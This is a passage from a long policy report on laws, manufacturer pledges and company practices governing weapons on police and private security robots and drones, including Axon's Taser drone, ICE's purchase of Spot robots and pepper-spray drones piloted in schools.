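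Legislators in Montana and Rhode Island also proposed laws on armed robots in 2025. Popular Science reports that Montana's would have applied to everyone, including local police. Neither proposal seems to have become a general law on such robots, since in June 2026 Mintz still called the Massachusetts bill the most advanced in the country.

### Why drones have more rules

Federal law restricts weapons on drones but has no equivalent rule for ground robots. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission, with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Congress already had an agency to regulate drones because they share the sky with passenger aircraft.

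The section takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from the law on bringing weapons into federal buildings, which covers anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. A gun or a bomb clearly qualifies, and a Taser might, since it can kill. It is less clear whether pepper gel does. It is also uncertain whether the section covers a drone flown only in a school corridor, since the FAA does not generally regulate flights inside buildings.

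In 2026 Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia announced the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act. According to his office, the bill would have the FAA create a streamlined process for approving police drones with "non-lethal weapons, such as a taser". The office argues that these drones would protect officers, captives and suspects during active threats.

The bill at least assumes that someone should approve the drones beforehand. But the FAA's expertise is in whether an aircraft will crash or hit another one. It has no particular knowledge of how many Taser shocks are safe, or of whether police will use the weapon on people they would once have talked to. People could easily take a streamlined FAA approval as proof that the weapon is safe for the person it hits, which the agency would not have examined.

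Many states also have drone laws, but counts of the states that "ban armed drones" differ because the statutes vary. Some apply only to the police. Minnesota forbids police to equip a drone with weapons, including less-lethal ones. Illinois's ban covers kinetic projectiles, chemical irritants and any other lethal or non-lethal weapon. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying a weaponised drone.

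Other states' laws are directed at the public. Nevada makes it a felony for a "person" to weaponise a drone, but Nevada law does not usually count a government body as a person, so it is arguable whether the ban applies to police departments. Vermont prohibits anyone from equipping a drone with a "dangerous or deadly weapon" or firing a projectile from one. Firing Taser darts from a drone would probably violate the projectile ban, but releasing pepper spray might not violate either part of the law.

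North Dakota's 2015 law is the best known, because headlines at the time announced that the state had legalised Taser drones. Rick Becker, the state representative who wrote the bill, wanted to ban all weapons on police drones, but after lobbying by a police association, legislators limited the ban to "lethal weapons". The law doesn't forbid a drone with a Taser or pepper spray, but it doesn't authorise one either, so the headlines overstated the change. Since 2018, a police department might also need the FAA's permission. San Francisco's supervisors left the same gap in their robot policy in 2022.

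In 2017, Connecticut considered a bill that would have banned armed drones but let police arm theirs, even with deadly weapons. The bill did not pass.

Guariglia's complaint that no laws protect people from armed police robots and drones is therefore about right for ground robots but too sweeping for drones. Minnesota's statute, for example, bars police from putting pepper spray on a drone but not on a ground robot such as Spot. This distinction makes little sense in practice, because it hardly matters to the person facing the machine whether it flies or walks. The Policing Project's *Police Robots* sensibly uses one set of rules for both.

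### What EFF and the police want from a law

The strictest of the main proposals comes from EFF. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argued that San Francisco's ban on deadly force was no longer enough. Guariglia wrote that a good policy would forbid all bodily harm by drones and ground robots, including with pepper spray, Tasers, rubber bullets and "kinetic strikes", in which the machine hits someone. Under such a policy, cities and states would also not buy armed models.

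The police want to keep the option of using robots to carry less-lethal weapons into a siege. Their best evidence comes from Lubbock, where gas from a robot brought out a man who had already shot at officers.

AB 2681 and H.5444 meet most of EFF's demands. Both cover drones and ground robots, both include less-lethal weapons, and H.5444 would make it a crime for police to own an armed robot outside the permitted uses. Neither adequately covers a robot that strikes someone. A robot with nothing mounted on it is not "equipped with a weapon", and H.5444's rule against restraint would prohibit pinning a person down but not necessarily knocking them over. Gutiérrez's bill is the only one of the three that clearly covers striking someone, but it doesn't meet EFF's first demand because it leaves out drones.

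SB 93 and New York's state bill place no limits on police, so they give police more than they asked for. The two stricter bills make no exception for police use of gas. Their exceptions for bombs and property help bomb squads but don't address the argument that persuaded Newsom.

A legislature could address that argument without a general exemption by letting a robot release gas when the person inside has used or is threatening to use a deadly weapon. The law would also require a named commander's approval, medics nearby and a full recording. This exception would cover Lubbock, but not the high-risk search warrants on San Diego's list or a lone man with a knife who is threatening nobody else. EFF would object that police tend to stretch exceptions, and Boston's use of its convention launchers on a baseball crowd shows that they can. But two California bills have failed, and a ban that permits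 a few well-defined uses may be the strictest a governor will sign.

EFF's demands also have a gap, because they mostly address what police do and what cities buy. The armed drones closest to regular use in the United States belong to a private company that is testing them in schools. EFF strongly objects to these drones, partly because an attacker might fire at one and hit people fleeing behind it. But a law that bound only police departments, like Minnesota's or the one proposed in New York City, would not stop the company. H.5444 would, because it applies to everyone and has no exception for school security. Its waiver for "educational" purposes would presumably not cover pepper-spraying an intruder in a school.

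### Outside the United States

The United Kingdom, the European Union, India and China do not appear to have national laws specifically for weapons on police ground robots. Police there work under general rules on force and weapons, some of which are stricter than anything in American law.

In Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 treats pepper sprays and Tasers as prohibited weapons, so a private security company could not put either on a robot without special government permission. Police officers may carry them and may use reasonable force. Under a code of practice for England and Wales, medical and technical advisers assess any new type of less-lethal weapon, and the Home Secretary must then approve it before police forces use it. Putting an approved Taser on a robot would change its range, aim and angle, so it ought to count as a new weapon and go through the same process, though the code was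 not written with robots in mind.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, allows police to kill only when the force is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the British soldiers who shot three IRA members in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to shoot. It still found a violation, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly. A court applying *McCann* to the Dallas bomb would examine all the hours before the explosion and ask whether police could have sent for gas masks or cleared the building.

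In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the same court ruled on the use of gas in the Moscow theatre siege. The judges accepted the decision to pump in an anaesthetic, given how many hostages were at risk, but found that Russia had violated the right to life because it had not prepared properly to evacuate and treat the people inside. Police in Europe who used a robot to send gas into a flat, with the nearest medics ten minutes away, would risk a similar ruling.

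EU member states control their own police weapons, and the EU has little say over them. The EU's AI Act regulates some police software, such as face recognition in public places, but has no rule on whether a robot may carry a weapon. A robot that a person steers by hand may also contain nothing that meets the Act's definition of AI. EU machinery safety rules exclude weapons, and EU drone rules generally leave police flights to national governments.

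India's criminal procedure code allows officers to disperse an unlawful assembly by force and does not specify how that force may be delivered, so the Haryana police needed no new law to drop tear gas on farmers from drones in 2024. India's 2021 national drone rules mostly concern registration, airspace and pilots' licences.

China's regulations on police weapons, which date from 1996, list batons, tear gas, water cannon and riot guns among the devices that officers may use in certain situations, such as riots. Officers must generally give a warning first. Tear gas released by a robot fits this list reasonably well. The list does not name AnBot's electric-shock device or the nets advertised for the spherical robot, but it is open-ended. The regulations are written as if an officer is always holding the weapon and can see the person it is meant for.

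## Private security robots and the limits manufacturers set

Most laws and bills on armed robots cover the police, or people who might build one to commit a crime. But shopping centres, hospitals, apartment complexes and stadiums also rent patrol robots. In most US states, little besides ordinary assault law and the manufacturer's terms of sale would stop an owner from arming one.

### What patrol robots carry and what guards may do

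Private patrol robots such as Knightscope's K5 currently carry sensors and noisemakers, not weapons. During the 2026 World Cup, four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs looked for security threats at a stadium near New York and at the broadcast centre in Dallas, FedScoop reports. Part of the demand comes from a shortage of guards. They quit at twice the rate of other workers, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026).

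Even an unarmed patrol robot can hurt someone. In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said the robot knocked him down and ran over his foot, while Knightscope said the boy had run into it. He was not badly hurt.

Whether a security company could go further and arm its robots depends largely on what a human guard may do. A guard may use reasonable force in self-defence against an attack that is happening or about to happen. A robot's operator can rarely rely on this defence, because they are somewhere else. For example, the operator could not claim self-defence against a drunk man kicking a K5 robot in an empty car park, because nobody is in danger.

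The owner may still protect the machine, because the law usually allows modest force to defend property, often after a request to stop. A guard could probably pull the man away from the robot. Pepper spray would be much harder to justify, and California makes it an offence to use tear gas or pepper spray except in self-defence.

Defence of others fits a remote-controlled robot far better. If a man is stabbing a shopper, any bystander may use reasonable force to stop him. That right depends on the danger to the shopper, so an operator watching through the robot's camera should have it too. But an operator who starts watching halfway through a fight may spray the person who was defending himself.

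Security robots are poorly suited to detaining people. Shopkeepers and their guards may generally hold someone they reasonably suspect of theft, for a reasonable time and in a reasonable way. A robot cannot search or handcuff anyone, but it could block a door, and doing so without good grounds is false imprisonment. In California, a private person who arrests someone for a felony they did not witness is protected only if the felony was actually committed. A company that detained people based on software alerts would therefore bear the legal risk of every false alert. The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would ban any use of robots to restrain people.

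Older court rulings on booby traps would be an obstacle to using a robot that applied force autonomously. In 1967 an Iowa couple tired of break-ins wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured the leg of Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award because owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), after a pistol rigged in a garage shot a 16-year-old in the face. It called such devices "without mercy or discretion", since a person who is present may realise that force is unnecessary.

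Both cases involved guns, so they do not clearly make it illegal for a robot to release pepper spray at intruders. But the robot's owner might have to show that a guard could lawfully have sprayed each person it hit, which would be hard if it sprayed a firefighter or a lost child.

Licensing rules are also written for human guards. In California, for example, guards must take a course before they carry pepper spray on duty. A state that let security companies arm robots would have to decide whether the operator needs the same licence as a guard, and whether an operator working from another state could hold one.

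### What unarmed robots achieve

If unarmed robots prevented a lot of crime, there would be little reason to arm them. Knightscope's best-known evidence that its robots reduce crime comes from Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, where police put a K5 robot in Salt Lake Park in 2019. Knightscope says that, compared with the same period a year earlier, crime reports fell by 46%, citations fell by 68%, and arrests rose by 27%.

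These figures prove very little. They compare the same park over time, so they can't separate the robot's effect from that of better lighting, more officers or an unusually bad previous year. The counts are also likely to be small. A drop from 13 crime reports to 7 is a fall of 46%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if the underlying crime rate had stayed the same. A K5 can't write citations, so fewer of them may mean that officers spent less time in the park. A rise in arrests could mean that the robot helped to catch people or that there were more people to catch.

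NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reported that when a fight broke out in the same park, a visitor, Cogo Guebara, pressed the robot's emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way and rolled on, stopping occasionally to ask people to keep the park clean. The button was not yet connected to the police, and calls went to Knightscope. Someone else had to call 911. A robot that looks like police equipment may therefore make people slower to get help unless someone is answering its calls.

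New York's experience was no better. The NYPD put a K5 in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and removed it after a few months. The robot worked overnight with an officer beside it and could not climb stairs. Private clients may well get more from a K5, particularly in a large car park that would otherwise have no patrol. But nobody seems to have tested this by assigning robots at random to some of a company's sites and comparing crime there with crime at the rest.

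None of this is a strong reason to add a weapon. If a robot cannot get help during a fight, a working link to a dispatcher is a higher priority than pepper spray.

### Whether people trust a robot that uses force

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2020), Lyons and colleagues studied how people react to a security robot that carries a weapon. They showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked three visitors' credentials, admitted those who passed and turned back those who did not, and used a non-lethal device on one of the three. The researchers varied how reliable the robot appeared and what they told participants about the intentions its designers had given it.

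Participants trusted the reliable robot more, and statements about its intentions also made it seem more trustworthy. They were more willing to see such robots used by the military than in public places.

In an earlier study from the same group, *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore and colleagues, 2019), 200 people watched a similar video, which left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did.

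These experiments measure acceptance by people who were in no danger from the robot. Someone who has been shocked by one on the way into work might answer differently. The experiments also can't show whether a robot deserves people's trust. That makes the result about intentions slightly worrying, because a manufacturer can write a reassuring statement much more easily than it can build a reliable machine, and people seem to give it credit for both. Better evidence would come from people who had met such a robot in person, including some it had wrongly turned away.

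### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. Mintz lists the other five as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree.

Boston Dynamics had good reason to worry that buyers would arm its robots. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot robot the company had sold and let people on the internet take turns firing it in a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt.

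The pledge relies mainly on contracts. Anyone who buys a Spot must accept terms that prohibit "any attempted weaponization", along with ethical principles under which the company will not work with people who want to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems. Police and other public safety customers in the United States must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). This requirement is stricter than the law in most states, which does not require a police robot policy.

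Enforcement is the weak point of these limits. Boston Dynamics says it would take "appropriate measures" if someone used its products for harm, but it did not answer when reporters asked what those measures were. It could presumably refuse repairs, software updates and further sales. That would matter more to a police department that needed spare batteries than to someone who needed the robot to work only once.

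The letter itself has several gaps:

- It covers robots with advanced mobility that can do many jobs, which leaves out most bomb-disposal robots, including the type used in Dallas.
- It promises to review what customers plan to do only "when possible".
- It does not define a weapon, so it is unclear whether a canister of tear gas in a robot's gripper counts.
- It says the companies have no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

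Resale is another problem, because a manufacturer's promise does not bind later owners. In 2024 an American company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for under $10,000. The robot looked like a Unitree. Unitree had signed the letter, and there is no sign that it approved the product, but Throwflame was still able to sell it.

### ICE's robot dogs

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's plan to buy Spot robots is the biggest test of these terms so far. ICE listed the purchase on August 27, 2026, in a public database of planned federal contracts. It expected to spend $1 million to $2 million without competitive bidding and listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of work, The Next Web found. By September 29, ICE had a contract to use Spot in places that might be dangerous for people, such as tunnels at the border with Mexico, according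 to *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026).

The sale that Boston Dynamics employees petitioned against covered four modified robots for $1.3 million. If that is the whole order, each robot costs about $325,000, more than three times Spot's starting price, though the total may include training and support.

Nothing published suggests that ICE plans to arm the robots. Its notice describes using them for inspection and hazard assessment, and Berkemeyer reports that a senior official told NBC News they would not make arrests.

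Critics worry more about the agency than about the robot. In the same week, ICE awarded a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs of gloves that give electric shocks through bare skin. ICE made the usual argument for substitution, that the gloves would let officers avoid more severe force. Sixteen senators had asked ICE to drop the purchase because they doubted it could use the gloves safely. An agency buying new less-lethal weapons in bulk could plausibly want one on a robot later, but the glove contract is not evidence that ICE does.

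Boston Dynamics's ban on weapons could in principle bind ICE. A federal agency that buys an ordinary commercial product normally accepts the seller's standard terms unless they conflict with federal law, and the ban does not obviously do so. It would apply only if the final contract included it, however, and because these robots are modified, the two sides may have negotiated their own terms.

Enforcing the ban would be much harder. A company in a dispute with a federal agency usually has to file a claim with the agency and then go to a special court or appeals board, which mostly awards money. Boston Dynamics would struggle to show that it had lost money, and the judges would be unlikely to order ICE to take a weapon off a robot. A person injured by the robot would not be a party to the contract and probably could not enforce it.

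The company's main power is to stop supplying an agency that breaks its promises, but ICE could then buy from another manufacturer. In late August, ICE also posted a market-research notice for four-legged robots in general, with draft specifications, according to Fortune (2026).

The requirement to publish a policy may be the most useful part of the terms, because outsiders can check whether it has been met. If ICE sends a Spot into a tunnel without first publishing one, Boston Dynamics will have to either object or admit that the requirement means little.

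### Companies that will not promise

One obvious alternative supplier is Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that did not sign the 2022 letter. A year earlier, its four-legged Vision 60 had appeared at a US Army trade show with a rifle made by Sword International on its back. Ghost's chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, defended letting military customers decide what to put on the robots. The US Army has since tested a Vision 60 with a rifle in the Middle East. A South Korean arms company bought a majority of Ghost in 2024. By early 2022, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had tried out unarmed Vision 60s for border patrols.

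Ghost's position is clear and reasonable for a military supplier, because a democratic government can decide for itself how to arm its soldiers. It becomes a problem when police or immigration officers buy the same machine, since the manufacturer has no rule against arming it and most states have no law against it.

Skydio, a leading American maker of police drones, seems to be moving the same way. On a podcast in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, was asked about the impression that Skydio would not let the military arm its drones. He said the company had "gotten some things wrong" and called it misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. Guariglia took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict what its customers do.

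That goes further than what Bry said, because he was asked about soldiers, and a company could easily allow weapons for an army but refuse them to police. Any US police department that put a gun on a Skydio drone would also need permission from the FAA, and some states forbid it. But Guariglia is right about the larger problem. Skydio supplies whole fleets to police departments, and one executive could change his mind and remove a restriction that many people had assumed was permanent. Bry himself said that Skydio had said things that "led folks" to believe there was a ban.

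### Axon's Taser drone

Axon set up a board of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy to advise it, but then overrode their advice.

The board spent more than a year studying Project ION, a proposal to mount a Taser on a drone or robot, The Markup (2023) reports. Under the version it considered, police would test the drone in a small pilot, only in situations where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun, according to the members' statement in AI News. Axon had therefore proposed to let the drone replace gunfire but not add to police use of force. In May 2022 the board still voted 8 to 4 against going ahead.

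On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* points out that Axon's ethics board had never evaluated that use. Board members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

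The new plan was much larger than the pilot. Axon would place drones in schools in advance and surround likely targets with cameras that streamed live video. Smith compared the drones to sprinklers, which are installed in a building to put out a fire before it spreads. Government Fleet reported that a human operator would make every decision to use force, after agreeing to take "legal and moral responsibility" for it, and that Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

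To its credit, Axon disclosed in an announcement carried by Police Magazine that a majority of the board had advised against police use of these drones. The company added that the review had taken place before the shootings in Uvalde and in Buffalo, New York. That was true, but it was a strange point to make in the plan's favour, because Axon could have asked the board again if the shootings had changed the case for the drone.

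The operator's promise to accept responsibility is also weaker than it sounds. A court decides who is liable, and a pilot's signed statement would not release Axon from a claim that its drone had a faulty camera. The promise might even encourage the company to think of mistakes as someone else's responsibility.

Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. By then Smith had paused the project. He called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had only expressed what might be possible.

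The board had no veto and its vote did not stop Axon, but the resignations and bad publicity did, at least for a while. Members can resign only once, and this kind of pressure works only on a company that cares what critics think. Axon does, because it sells cameras and software to police departments across the country.

Axon paused its Taser drone project but never cancelled it. In January 2023, reporters expected Smith to bring the idea back at a company conference in Las Vegas. He announced partnerships with several drone companies instead, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Later that year, Axon bought Sky-Hero, whose drones can carry the 165-decibel noise device. Isaacs and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the Taser drone was "still on the table". In 2025, Kunz and colleagues were still studying what longer shocks from a drone might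 do to the skin. As of late 2026, Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale or announced a release date.

### Campus Guardian Angel

While Axon waited, the start-up behind Campus Guardian Angel took up the idea. Its founder, Justin Marston, had seen how well small drones worked against armed men in Ukraine. He also compares his product to fire sprinklers. The company's pilots fly the drones, so neither a police officer nor a teacher decides whether to use force.

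#### What has happened so far

The Florida Department of Education announced the first state pilot in November 2025 (*Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts*). The legislature provided $557,000 for one high school in each of three districts, or about $186,000 per school. Georgia's legislators approved roughly $500,000 for five schools, and a charter school in Colorado is paying for its own system.

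In early 2026 the company expected the Florida drones to be working by the end of March, but by May Marston was promising them for August. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that workers were still finishing the installation when students returned that month. By mid-October, pilots could launch the drones at Deltona High School, Roebuck reports. As of late July, Georgia had not chosen its five schools. Nobody seems to have reported a drone being used on a real attacker, or on anyone by mistake.

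Deltona has about 40 drones in 13 boxes, placed in busy areas such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. The company chose not to cover the whole school. Drones would presumably take longer to reach an attack in an uncovered wing, which makes the 15-second target less impressive. The 15 seconds also start only when somebody presses a button. The safety consultant Michael Dorn told Blad that if several teachers press their buttons at once, the pilots first have to work out where the gunman is.

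Closed doors are an even bigger problem, especially for a product partly inspired by the Uvalde shooting, where the gunman was inside classrooms. The drones can break some windows with a spike, but not those coated in the ballistic film that schools install to keep gunmen out.

#### What the tests show

The company has given 25 demonstrations around the country, about half of them in Texas schools, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*. In January 2026 police and paramedics joined a drill at Champion High School in Boerne, Texas, while the students were on holiday. Drones searched rooms, carried medical supplies to actors and distracted a pretend gunman. At Deltona in May, three drones circled a plastic dummy with their strobes flashing until an officer tackled it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

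These drills can show that a pilot in Austin can find someone in a Florida cafeteria, but not how a gunman will react, because a dummy does not shoot back, run into a crowd or grab a hostage. One critic told The Washington Times that "a killer can continue to shoot through distractions".

The best evidence that distraction might work comes from a different machine, a simulated ground robot. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), 150 people at a university played a school shooter while the robot tried to get in the way. A robot that moved right in front of them with a siren, lights and smoke cut the number of victims by 47%, compared with no robot. The effect is large and worth following up, but the participants were playing a game in which nothing could hurt them, and smoke in a real corridor would also blind the children trying to escape.

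If sirens, strobes and pepper gel fail, pilots aim to ram the attacker with a drone at 60 to 70 miles an hour. At 70, the drone carries about twice as much energy as it would at 50, the speed given in earlier reports. A blow like that to the head could be fatal, so the company is wrong to call it "non-lethal".

Florida plans to judge the pilot by the number of violent incidents, response times, and whether parents, staff and students feel safer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Only the response times will be of much use in judging the drones. People may feel safer whether or not they are, and the drones should have little effect on the number of violent incidents because, Marston says, they would not break up an ordinary fight.

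No pilot of this size could measure lives saved. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths by late May 2026. Suppose there are about 30 in a full year, spread across roughly 100,000 public schools:

expected shootings per year at nine schools = 9 × 30 / 100,000 = 0.0027

That is one about every 370 years. High schools face a higher risk than the average school, but even at five times the risk, the wait would be more than 70 years. False alarms will come much sooner. A more useful evaluation would therefore count every mistaken launch and run surprise drills in which some of the people carrying objects are harmless. The drills could also include a plain-clothes officer with a gun.

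Florida approved another $564,000 over the summer, before results were available, and three more districts are due to join. In May, the U.S. House Appropriations Committee said that schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on American-made "non-lethal drone systems".

#### Who sets the rules for the pilots

The company sets most of the rules on when these drones may use force. Marston says they could be used against a student with a knife but not in a schoolyard fight. That limit is sensible, but he set it himself and could change it. After a serious brawl, a school that already has 40 drones might want to use them more widely, as Boston's police did with the launchers they had acquired for a convention.

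A pilot who sprayed a gunman would have a good claim to be defending others. If the target turned out to be a student with a phone, the student could sue the company for assault or negligence. He might also be able to sue under the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *West v. Atkins* (1988), a case about a prison doctor, that a private contractor doing the state's work can count as part of the state. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison. If judges treated the pilots the same way, the company would have less protection from lawsuits than the police do. That could make the company careful, but one bad mistake could also put a small start-up out of business and leave the injured student unable to collect damages.

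Customers can set limits too. *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?* (Magill, 2025) reports that two Texas districts were interested in the drones but not in the pepper spray or flash-bangs. Drones without those weapons would still give police live video and distract an attacker, with far less risk to a student whom the operator mistook for the attacker. They would be a good choice for a first trial if the contract also ruled out ramming.

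Legislators and the company disagree about whether the drones can replace guards. Matt Dubnik, who chairs Georgia's House subcommittee on education spending, said they could protect schools without police officers. Marston says schools with drones still need officers, and he is surely right, because a drone cannot arrest anyone or stop someone's bleeding.

### How far a promise can replace a law

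Company promises have had some effect. No American police department is known to have armed a Spot, and Axon's pause has kept Taser drones out of schools for more than four years. Promises also apply where legislators have not acted, and a manufacturer can adopt one quickly.

A manufacturer's promise to limit its robots binds only that manufacturer. After Axon stepped back from school drones, Campus Guardian Angel met the demand. A police department that Boston Dynamics turned away could buy from Ghost Robotics instead. Losing sales to less careful competitors gives the more careful company a reason to reconsider its promise.

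This may be partly why Boston Dynamics wants a law. It sent a representative to testify for the Senate version of the Massachusetts bill in July 2025. The company already refuses to arm its robots, so it would give up nothing under the bill, which would also protect its brand from people who put guns on them. The company's self-interest doesn't make the bill any worse.

Until such laws pass, public buyers can strengthen manufacturers' promises. A city could copy the manufacturer's ban on weapons into its own robot policy, so that an officer who armed a Spot would break a city rule as well as a sales contract. The contract could require the maker to keep the ban for as long as the city owned the robot, even if a new chief executive disagreed with it. It could also state explicitly that anyone the robot injured may enforce the contract.

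A state generally cannot regulate how the federal government does its work, so even H.5444 would be unlikely to stop ICE or other federal agents from arming a robot in Boston. Only Congress or the Department of Homeland Security could set a rule that binds ICE. The main written limit on arming ICE's robot dogs is a sales condition, and the company that wrote it has not said what it would do if ICE ignored it.
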